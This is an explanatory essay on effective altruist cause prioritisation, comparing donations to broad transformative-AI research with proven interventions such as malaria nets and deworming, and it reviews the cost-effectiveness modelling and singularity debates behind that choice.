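# Should effective altruist donors pay for broad study of transformative AI, or only for proven interventions?

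## The question and how it arose

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how given resources can do the most good. Its members broadly agree that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others, but much less on which problems the money should go to. One of their longest-running disputes is about artificial intelligence (AI).

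Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give away. She could give it to a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets where malaria kills many young children. Researchers have tested these nets in controlled trials, so she can estimate, with some error, how many deaths her money will prevent. The nets are a proven intervention, meaning a charitable programme whose effects good studies have measured and whose cost per unit of benefit can be estimated. She could instead give the money to a group that studies what might happen when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, and how people could avoid the worst outcomes. If that research succeeds, it might help to save everyone alive. But nobody has measured what such research achieves, and no trial could do so, because the disaster would happen at most once and there is no second world to use as a control group.

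Some people who favour the research would spend much more than $10,000 on it. They think humanity should study the possible routes to transformative AI broadly before anyone builds it, even if this costs a significant share of world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year). Their opponents think charity should fund interventions with results measured in studies, and that even modest sums for AI research are too much.

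Effective altruists call this kind of choice cause prioritisation, because it is between whole problems and not just between charities that work on the same one. They usually weigh a problem's size, its neglectedness (how little money and work it receives relative to its size) and its tractability (how much of it additional money or work would solve). Even for a huge problem, a donation may be a poor use of $10,000 if nobody has a workable plan, or if others have already funded all the workable ones.

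### What the money would study

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition leaves open how such a system would work and whether it would resemble a human mind. The singularity hypothesis is the stronger claim that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans, ending the continuity of human history. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an improved successor, which could do the same. Someone can expect transformative AI but doubt that there will be an explosion. The difference affects how much to prepare, because a sudden change may not leave time to correct mistakes after they appear, as gradual change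 would.

Around 2010, discussion of what to do about transformative AI centred on LessWrong, a group blog and forum, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. People there discussed roughly four "Singularity strategies". The institute itself planned to design a "Friendly AI", whose goals would stay good for people however intelligent it became. Others preferred to start with brain emulation, or "uploading", which means copying the structure of a human brain into software in enough detail that the software thinks as the person did. That way, the first minds to surpass ours would at least have started out human. Others wanted to enhance human intelligence biologically and leave the problem to the more intelligent people who resulted. Some wanted to delay AI, through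 regulation or persuasion, until somebody knew how to proceed.

*Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), by Wei Dai, a computer engineer and early theorist of digital money, is a fair example of the argument. He assumed that humanity will eventually want at least one friendly superintelligence, because a world with no minds above the human level seems unlikely to stay that way for billions of years. He argued that whether to build it directly or improve people first depends partly on how hard it is to build. If the job needs at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there is little point in trying it now. The choice also depends on the danger of building an unfriendly AI by accident, which he expected to rise and then fall as the builders' intelligence increased (presumably because dull builders produce nothing that works and brilliant ones recognize the danger). He guessed that people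 are just barely clever enough to build an unsafe superintelligence, and would have been surprised if they were also clever enough to build a safe one. He therefore thought the chance of success was low, "even if given unlimited financial resources". He suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to raise the number of geniuses, while trying to hold back all significant AI work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had argued instead that enhancement might arrive too late, and that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help in only a small range of circumstances and would be irrelevant or harmful in a large range. Wei Dai replied that working on it could just as well cause harm. If an unsafe AI is about as hard to build as enhanced humans are, and a safe AI is much harder, then work on safe AI draws resources away from enhancement and leaks ideas to builders who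 care less about safety. A later commenter on the post doubted that geniuses would help, since someone would have to persuade them to work on the danger, and they might choose to speed up AI instead.

Most of this dispute depends on the relative difficulty of three technologies, and nobody had good estimates of that. Wei Dai admitted this, and thought that without formal tools for this kind of uncertainty, people could do only a little better than gut instinct.

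Broad study would try to fill this gap by comparing many routes to and through transformative AI, including delay, instead of developing a single one. In practice it would mean estimating how hard and dangerous each route is, working out how progress on one speeds up or slows down the others, and finding out whether any government or group of governments could enforce a delay. One contributor to the 2011 discussion wanted an organisation to plan how to use uploading or enhancement for safety if either arrived, and to track new information that affected such plans. The contributor wrote that this would obviously be a priority in twenty years, but that by then it might be too late for some of the work.

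Broad study overlaps with AI safety research, the technical and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Safety research can be narrower, because a researcher may assume one route to advanced AI and try to make it less dangerous. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still takes the broader view, describing a set of "grand challenges" that an intelligence explosion would raise, some of them before any trustworthy superintelligence exists to help. It argues that change would come too fast for long deliberation or trial and error, so people must prepare in advance.

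### Three questions about money

Someone who says that "we" should spend more on such work may mean that it should get a larger share of world product, that it should get a larger share of philanthropy, or that it is the best use of the next donation. Economists call that next donation, given on top of what others already give, marginal. These are separate claims, and people who confuse them tend to misunderstand each other.

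Around the start of 2017, the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked in *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment* whether it would seem unreasonable for human beings, if they were about to replace themselves as the most intelligent agents on the planet, to spend 1 percent of their effort, or 0.1 percent, reasoning about the transition. He counted, from a database of projects, about $9 million a year for research on aligning human-level AI with human aims. Of that, $5 million paid for technical work in 24 projects with a median budget of $100,000. World product was then about $75 trillion, so 0.1 percent would come to $75 billion, more than 8,000 times as much. The comparison appeals to a sense of proportion but doesn't show what the extra billions would buy, and Critch himself said that throwing undirected money at the problem was not the solution. The economist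 Charles Jones has since tried to calculate how much spending is justified. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he finds that a 1 percent risk of death, spread over two decades, could warrant spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it.

Even if Critch and Jones are both right, that doesn't necessarily mean the donor should give her $10,000 to AI research. Most of world product pays for ordinary consumption and investment, whereas her money would otherwise buy bed nets. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dollar of ordinary spending in a rich country produces 1 unit of good, a dollar of AI research produces 10, and a dollar of nets produces 100. The world should then move far more money from ordinary spending into both AI research and nets, but the donor should buy nets.

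Donors can also reach the same pair of answers by judging the quality of the available organisations. GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, took roughly this position in a blog post about the Singularity Institute. It wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. It thought the institute's people shared its aim of doing as much good as possible, but it did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell did not say how much the world should spend, so it did not argue for "far more", but it did separate the importance of a problem from the merit of one organisation working on it.

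In *Outside Views and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Wei Dai wrote that even a small probability of an intelligence explosion would justify investing much more in preparing for it than people did at the time. The post also criticised what he took to be MIRI's plan, which was for a small team to one day build a Friendly AI ("FAI") to a very high standard of proof. He argued that any such design would contain many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world permanently, and that philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems. He feared that the team would get the answers wrong while believing them right, and was not much worried that it would fail and waste its donors' money. He wanted MIRI to move resources into training safety experts and pushing for regulation. He thought a large, open programme of academic research would also be unsafe, because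 impatient people would use its results before the safety work was complete. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and that he saw no strong reason why all of them should depend on unsolved philosophy. If Wei Dai was right, though, donors who believed in the cause could do harm by funding it.

A donor can also consistently believe that the world should spend little on the problem and that the next donation should go to it. In 2017 the field was spending about one-eleventh of $100 million a year. Someone who thought the world should spend just $100 million a year, a tiny share of world product, might well have given the field the next $10,000.

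One percent of world economic output when Critch was writing was $750 billion, more than any foundation owns, so only governments and companies could have spent that much. Donors might therefore leave the subject to governments, which can tax, or they might pay for the early work that governments neglect, in the hope that public money will follow.

### The movement up to 2015

Effective altruism grew out of attempts to compare charities that fight poverty and disease. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 after finding that charities could seldom tell them what a donation would achieve. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early recommendations were mostly for work on health and poverty in the developing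 world, where donors could look at trials and costs.

The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, was older than either group and appealed for money on quite different grounds. Yudkowsky's case rested on scope and marginal impact. He argued that people's feelings barely respond to numbers, so donors must consciously work out how much is at stake, and that nothing compares with the whole future of intelligent life. Hardly anybody worked on the danger from AI, while established causes had many people and a lot of money. He accepted that if millions of people had been working on Friendly AI and ten on the environment, there would have been a case for giving the next dollar to the environment. His appeal therefore depended on the field staying small, and a donor who hears it today has to check whether it still is.

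These two ways of thinking shared many readers, and during the early 2010s they became parts of one movement. The merger wasn't easy, and in 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. The subject was still little studied. In the discussion under Wei Dai's 2013 post, a MIRI staff member estimated that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would need about two and a half years to write *Superintelligence*, the book that later brought the danger to wide public attention, and that it would cover perhaps a tenth of the basics.

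The disagreement reached the general press in 2015, after the EA Global conference in San Francisco. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who sympathised with the movement's aims, wrote in Vox that he had come away worried. In his view, effective altruism had begun as a campaign against global poverty and was turning into a way of paying for computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the event had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

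Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, published a reply. They wrote that effective altruism had always involved choosing between problems as well as between charities, and that people unsurprisingly chose differently. Only a minority worked on AI, they said, and not everyone should, but the right number was "quite a bit above zero". They refused to defend the "rounding error" remark, because people still suffer and die from easily preventable conditions. Relieving hunger and disease also has lasting effects, they argued, since healthier people learn and produce more. They called the movement a "big tent" with room for both camps.

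This was a sensible way to keep the peace, and it probably described most members accurately, but it gives the donor with $10,000 very little help. "Above zero" is an answer about how many people in the world should work on AI, and nearly anyone could accept it. One commenter on the reply pointed out that many people who would not give their own next donation to any AI charity would still give some money to AI safety if they were dividing up all the funding in the world. Another warned that donors who look only at the next dollar may each choose reasonably but together divide the total poorly.

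### The argument in five premises

Most versions of the case for funding follow the same steps. Advocates are concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

1. The danger is likely enough: there is a real chance that transformative AI will arrive and cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Research done in advance can reduce that chance.
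3. The stakes are so large that even a small reduction is worth a great deal.
4. Society should therefore spend much more on such research than it does.
5. A marginal donation does more good here than in proven interventions.

Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *V* the value of what it would destroy, and *r* the fraction of that probability that a research programme removes. The programme's expected value (the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability) is then *p* × *r* × *V*, before subtracting the cost. To conclude that society should spend much more on the research, one has to compare this product with the programme's cost and with the other things that society could buy.

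The important quantity for the donor is how much *r* rises when somebody adds $10,000 to what the field already has. That depends on who is ready to spend the money, what they would do with it, and how much others are about to give, including people whom AI has made rich. The increase may be tiny even if the whole programme would be very valuable. The donation could also lower *r*, if Wei Dai was right that some safety work brings the danger closer.

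## What it means for an intervention to be proven

Donors who prefer bed nets often say that about $5,000 saves a child's life. Nobody knows which of the children under the nets would otherwise have died, so the figure comes from a calculation that combines trial results with surveys, price lists and a good deal of judgement. GiveWell publishes its version line by line, so outsiders can check which parts researchers have measured.

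### From a $5 net to a life saved

Buying a net and getting it to a household costs roughly $5. Protecting a child under five costs more, because some nets go unused and most of the people who sleep under the others are older. According to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), a net in Uganda costs $4.25, 63 percent of nets are used, 1.8 people sleep under each used net, and 17 percent of those people are under five. One net therefore covers about 0.19 children under five (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17), and covering one child costs about $22.

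GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* contains the rest of the calculation for Nigeria, for a $96 million grant made in December 2024 to the foundation, which buys nets for national campaigns. The steps for each $1 million are as follows.

| Step | Best guess | Result for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 | about 49,500 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | about 38,500 additional children |
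| Years of protection | 1.2 | about 46,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% | about 310 deaths expected |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | about 170 deaths averted |

That makes about $5,875 for each young child's death averted. GiveWell then deducts 4 percent of the estimated benefit for factors specific to the charity and 15 percent for the chance that its grant merely replaces other funders' money, which raises the Nigerian figure to about $7,200. GiveWell's final figure is lower, about $4,300 per life saved, apparently because it also counts people over five. GiveWell expected the whole grant to avert about 17,000 deaths among young children and 10,000 among older people. The popular phrase is therefore slightly wrong, since more than a third of the lives saved are not young children's.

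The newest figures are similar. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant, GiveWell's largest ever, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at a little over $4,100 per death averted.

Earlier estimates were much lower. GiveWell once put the cost at $182 to $1,126 per death averted. By 2011 it had raised the estimate to just under $2,300, having decided that published figures were too low because campaigns couldn't aim nets only at the children most likely to die. An analyst also noticed that GiveWell was claiming nets could save more lives than malaria took, according to official figures. GiveWell feared for a time that the true cost was five to ten times higher, but concluded that nets also prevent deaths officially attributed to other causes. The cost may rise further as donors finish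 funding the cheapest places.

### Which parts are measured

Researchers have measured the effect of nets on malaria better than almost anything else in the calculation. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2012) cites a review in which the five trials that measured deaths found about 5.5 fewer a year for every 1,000 children protected. GiveWell now relies mainly on a later review of 23 trials that assigned nets at random. It found that nets cut malaria cases by 45 percent, and GiveWell estimates the effect on deaths from that reduction.

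Those trials took place in earlier years and in other places, and mosquitoes have since become more resistant to the main insecticide. In 2023 GiveWell reduced the effect by roughly 5 to 30 percent for resistance, depending on the country and the type of net. For the DRC grant it also tried to check whether the trial results still held. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that provinces there received nets at different times, so analysts could compare children born just before and just after a campaign. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, mortality was 16 percent lower among children born in the year after a campaign, while GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14 percent. The match is encouraging, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so the result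 for that year alone is compatible with no effect. Combining that group with the later groups of children gives a clearer result. This evidence gives donors who trust the trials some reason to trust them in DRC as well, but it doesn't require donors who distrust the trials to change their minds.

The death rate without nets is much less certain, because many of the countries where malaria kills the most people don't reliably record causes of death. For DRC, GiveWell averaged three estimates of the share of children who die before age five: 6.8, 9.0 and 9.3 percent. It then attributed 35.5 percent of these deaths directly to malaria and added 0.569 indirect deaths for each direct one, for a total of 56 percent. Its staff think this could be wrong by 30 percent either way. In Nigeria, moving the malaria death rate from the low end of GiveWell's range to the high end changes the value of the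 grant from 7 to 22 times that of giving poor people cash. No other input in the Nigerian table matters as much. These ranges are based on how unsure GiveWell's staff feel, and they cover only the middle half of what they think possible.

Other inputs are guesses about what would happen if GiveWell gave nothing. In 2023 it put the chance that other funders would replace its money for nets at 20 to 60 percent, but only 5 percent for a later campaign in the Congolese province of Ituri, after cuts in foreign aid. The $276 million grant will pay for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional. The Global Fund, which finances much of the world's malaria control, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. GiveWell now expects it to spend that money on delivery.

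GiveWell has also found mistakes in its own work. It had assumed that only 5 to 10 percent of people would get nets without a campaign. After a deliberate search for errors in 2023, it looked at household surveys and raised the figure for young children to between 25 and 30 percent. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that this cut the programme's estimated value by 20 to 25 percent but changed no grant decisions. Checking disease figures against several sources had a larger effect, leading GiveWell to drop a $20 million net campaign in one Nigerian state and to put over $29 million into malaria work in Chad.

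Comparing nets with other programmes requires moral judgements, although estimating the cost per life does not. GiveWell assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year, 116 to averting the death of a child under five, and 73 to averting the death of an older person. In the Nigerian case, 170 deaths at 116 units each make about 20,000 units for $1 million, or 0.02 per dollar. Cash transfers produce about 0.003 per dollar by the benchmark that GiveWell (2026) describes, and GiveWell rounds the ratio to six. Young children's lives make up half of the benefits it models, so the total is about 12 times cash. Adding 53 percent for other effects and making the two deductions gives GiveWell's final figure of 15. No experiment could show that 116 is right, and a donor who used 50 instead would rank some programmes differently.

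Higher incomes later in life make up another 30 percent of the modelled benefits. In 2023 GiveWell based its estimate of this effect on two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria, and discounted it by 70 percent because it doubted the evidence.

GiveWell (2025) calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough", which seems fair. In the DRC case, its best guess is 16 times the benchmark, and the middle half of its range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. So the estimate for a proven intervention can still be off by a factor of two or three. The uncertainty about AI research is much larger, because estimates of the chance of catastrophe and of how much of that chance research could remove may each be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

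### Deworming

Deworming programmes give children pills against intestinal worms and the parasitic worms that cause schistosomiasis. As the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* explains, the drugs are so cheap and have so few side effects that programmes hand them out without testing anyone for infection. The pills do reduce infection, but it is harder to say whether this makes much difference to the children's lives. Economists and epidemiologists have argued about that question so bitterly that people call the dispute the "worm wars".

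The main reason for donors to fund deworming is that treated children may earn more as adults. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming charities comprehensive summary* traces the evidence for long-term effects mostly to one trial in Kenya, run by the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer. Groups of schoolchildren received different amounts of treatment between 1998 and 2003, and later surveys found higher incomes among those who received more. But GiveWell conceded in 2016 that the evidence for short-term effects on health was thin, so little explained how the pills could raise incomes years later. Infections in the Kenyan trial were also substantially heavier than in most places that run deworming programmes today, according to GiveWell's *Combination Deworming (Mass Drug Administration Targeting Both Schistosomiasis and Soil-Transmitted Helminths)*.

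GiveWell recommended deworming for years while admitting all this. It borrowed the statistician John Tukey's distinction between judging what is true and deciding what to do, and observed that the researchers were mostly arguing about what is true, whereas a donor has to decide what to do. Suppose deworming does 50 times as much good as cash if the Kenyan result holds elsewhere, and nothing if it doesn't. A donor who thinks there is a one in five chance that it holds should value deworming at 10 times cash, even though she thinks it will probably achieve nothing.

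Critics questioned the size of the possible gain as well as its likelihood. SoGive, a charity-analysis group, spent about 200 hours on the question and lowered its estimate to between 6 and 10 times cash, noting that healthier workers may gain jobs and pay partly at other workers' expense. *A can of worms* found no significant long-run effect on happiness and judged the true effect to be zero or very small.

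In August 2022 GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities, though the Kenyan trial supporting deworming hadn't failed. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell had adopted a new criterion, a high likelihood of significant impact, and that the programmes might still receive money through another of its funds. By SoGive's count, GiveWell had directed around $40 million to deworming in the year to June 2022. The best-known adviser on proven charities had thus spent years recommending deworming because it had a modest chance of a large benefit. People who fund AI research reason in much the same way, though the argument for deworming started from a trial that recorded participants' incomes.

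### Pulling estimates towards a prior

Karnofsky had already explained why GiveWell distrusts large estimates that rest on thin evidence. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), on GiveWell's blog, he criticised people who multiply several guesses together and give to the charity with the highest result. Some had told him that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. Giving What We Can had recommended a deworming charity because of a published cost of $3.40 per year of healthy life. Also in 2011, GiveWell found that the World Health Organization's published figures for deworming were wrong by a factor of about 100.

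His objection started from ordinary cases. Someone sees a child drowning and can save her by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Anyone who compared only the estimates would leave the child to drown. Donors who reasoned this way would also give charities no reason to publish their results, because an opaque charity in a promising field would look as good as a transparent one.

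Karnofsky's remedy was to start with a prior, meaning what one believes about such projects before seeing the estimate. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, does something similar by treating every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and only a beer with many such reviews gets close to five.

For charities he assumed that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, or bell curves. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the estimate be *x* with an error of standard deviation *e*. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean.) The adjusted expectation is then

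(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the derivation for GiveWell.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, where 1 is the good that a typical project does. Someone estimates that a new project will do 1,000, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of 1,000. The formula gives 1.001 ÷ 1.000001, or about 1.001, which is barely above the prior. If the estimate had been 10, with an error of 10, the result would have been about 1.09, so the smaller claim leads to a higher final estimate. Karnofsky thought this solved the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes an absurdly large promise or threat to extract a small sum.

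This result depends largely on assuming a bell curve. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, a project with a value of 1,000 lies 999 standard deviations above the mean, so the prior gives it almost no chance. But some charities may do ten or a hundred times as much good as others. In that case, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, fits better. Karnofsky mentioned this possibility but did not work through it.

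Using natural logarithms, let the prior have a median of 1 (a logarithm of 0) and a log standard deviation of 1. The estimate is still 1,000, whose logarithm is 6.9, and it is typically wrong by a factor of ten, which is a log standard deviation of 2.3. The estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 2.3²), or about 0.16. The adjusted logarithm is 0.16 × 6.9, or about 1.1, which gives an adjusted median of about 3. The mean, which matters to a donor who maximises expected value, rises from 1.6 under the prior to about 4.6. This is a severe cut from the rough claim of 1,000, but the project could still be the best one available.

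If charities themselves commonly differ by a factor of ten, the prior is wider and gets the same weight as the estimate, so the median rises to about 32. Some distributions have still longer tails. Suppose that, at every level of quality, projects ten times as good are one-tenth as common. With the same tenfold error, very large claims are then divided by a fixed factor of about 200, so a claim of a million is reduced to about 5,000. The log-normal prior in the first example would reduce the same claim to a median of about 9, and the bell curve, with an error as large as the claim, would still give 1.

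Commenting on the post, Toby Ord of Giving What We Can agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits extreme cases. He added that even health programmes don't quite fit a log-normal curve, because some do net harm. A log-normal distribution includes only positive values, so it also can't represent AI safety work that brings the danger closer.

Another commenter, David Barry, quantified the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and supposed that it described the best 5 percent of charities of that kind. If the middle 95 percent of them differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ only by a factor of 10, it saves one for $260. So two people can accept the same formula and estimate and still disagree about whether to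 give.

Karnofsky said that he couldn't usefully state the right prior for charity. He trusted his intuitions more than his formal model, and he thought people often lose accuracy when they try to write the adjustment down. A rough estimate well above the usual range is probably too high. How much too high depends on which past projects one compares it with, and there is no agreed list of comparable projects for research on transformative AI.

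The problem gets worse when a donor chooses among many options. Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explained why the option that looks best usually disappoints, even when the estimates are right on average. Imagine ten projects that all achieve nothing, with estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5, so a donor who picks that project should expect to be disappointed. Karnofsky didn't name this effect, but Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treats his adjustment as one of the proposed solutions. The programmes GiveWell favours are also affected, since it picks the best-looking ones from a long list, but less so because their estimates have smaller errors.

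### Hits-based giving

Five years later, Karnofsky defended grants that will probably fail. He was by then running Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. In *Hits-based giving* (2016), he wrote that the organization was open even to work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing. At an event that Open Philanthropy (2017) recorded, he compared this with venture capital, where an investor may lose everything on nine of ten companies and still do very well because the tenth becomes enormous.

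Open Philanthropy argued for funding unproven work by citing cases from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crops in poor countries. Many people regard that research as the start of the Green Revolution, which some credit with saving more than a billion people from starvation. By one account, the heiress Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving later added the March of Dimes, a charity that backed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine when many scientists were sceptical. A donor who insisted on proven interventions would have funded none of this work.

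People found these cases by looking for successes. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced an interview with Karnofsky by saying he had been searching for philanthropy's biggest success stories. Coefficient Giving likewise describes commissioning case studies of highly effective giving. Nobody has counted the equally bold grants that achieved nothing, and without that count we can't tell whether such grants are worth making. If a success does 1,000 times as much good as an ordinary grant of the same size, they are excellent when one in a hundred succeeds and poor when one in 10,000 does. The breakthroughs might also have come a few years later without the donor, who should then take credit only for those years. Open Philanthropy warned that its examples illustrated the size of the effects, not whether they were good.

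Still, the cases are some evidence against Karnofsky's first calculation. One success on the scale of the Green Revolution, however people found it, is enough to show that a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 badly misdescribes what grants can do. But a donor also needs to know how often such successes occur before she funds another attempt, and a single success can't establish that.

Even with better evidence on frequency, these cases would differ from AI research. Plant breeders could see whether a new wheat grew, and doctors could see whether children caught polio, but research on an unprecedented catastrophe may succeed without anyone being able to tell. Coefficient Giving's bets also rest heavily on staff opinion, and it says it has to make judgement calls about how often policy grants succeed and how long their effects last. When it compared methods with GiveWell in 2022, the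 same grants looked only 18 percent better under its own method, but those were grants that both organisations could model.

### Could everyone fund only what is proven?

Bed nets were once unproven, and somebody had to pay for the 23 trials that tested them before GiveWell could recommend them. If every donor and government had refused to fund anything without measured results, nobody would have run the trials, and there would be no proven interventions to fund now.

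GiveWell doesn't follow such a strict rule. It says about 5 percent of the grants it made in 2025 went to research, scoping and planning outside its main programmes. One of its funds pays for pilot projects as well as established ones. In 2017, GiveWell argued that more research on deworming would cost a small fraction of what governments and charities spend on the pills and might multiply the value of that spending. Coefficient Giving, which also funds less proven work, is paying $212 million of the $276 million for nets in DRC.

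A single donor can still fund only proven interventions without contradicting herself. She may think that governments and research foundations are better than she is at choosing experiments, and that somebody should pay for the bed nets once the experiments are over. This is a sensible division of labour, but it is based on her own competence, so it gives her no reason to tell people who are good at choosing experiments to stop funding them.

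Donors could also widen the rule to include research that will end in a measurement. A trial of an unproven vaccine would qualify, because in a few years the donor will know whether the vaccine worked and can stop paying if it didn't. This version avoids the problem of the strict one and still excludes much AI research, including most broad study of the routes to transformative AI. The objection to that study would then be that it may never produce a result that would show donors they should stop, rather than that it is unproven, which was once true of bed nets.

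## How likely transformative AI and a catastrophe from it are

The first premise combines the chance that transformative AI arrives within some period with the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. Suppose Anna puts the chance of arrival at 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe after it at 2 percent, while Ben puts both at 10 percent. They agree that the overall risk is 1 percent, but if both became certain that transformative AI was coming, Anna's estimate would rise to 2 percent and Ben's to 10 percent. Most of the new evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns arrival, with far less on what would follow.

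### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

For years the best-known reason to fear AI was the singularity hypothesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides it into three parts: the general intelligence of self-improving machines, a sustained period in which that intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, and a discontinuity in human history, by which time the machines are many times more intelligent than humans. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim of sustained, accelerating growth.

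Intelligence would have to grow very fast. At 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Real quantities can follow such a curve for a while and then stop. For example, a 1960 model implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026.

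Thorstad calls these claims extraordinary, asks for correspondingly strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept adding researchers and money while research productivity fell eighteenfold. AI systems doing the research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining ideas would be hard for them to find too.

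Bottlenecks also limit how quickly AI can improve. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly start building those thousands of times faster. Hardware has physical limits too. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them.

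Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance.

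Thorstad also finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion thin. I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person and helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without designing anything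 comparable.

Bostrom modeled the rate of AI progress as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. His argument for an intelligence explosion assumed that this difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He supported this by claiming that computer capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the effort had risen enormously.

Thorstad says the hypothesis helped shift philanthropic giving from global health and development to preventing existential catastrophe. If he is right that the hypothesis is improbable, donors who made that shift need a different argument for it. He approves of attempts to find one, but thinks they need stronger support.

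### Can research outrun its own difficulty?

Thorstad's criticisms undermine the arguments that Chalmers and Bostrom gave, but they don't show that growth will slow soon enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, provided the research done by AI grows faster than the difficulty.

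Suppose each improvement takes 50 percent more work than the one before, but doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do in a year. Each improvement then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, an endless series of improvements would take four years, provided nothing else limited progress. But if each improvement adds only 40 percent to the amount of research, the intervals lengthen and progress slows. Returns diminish in both cases, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

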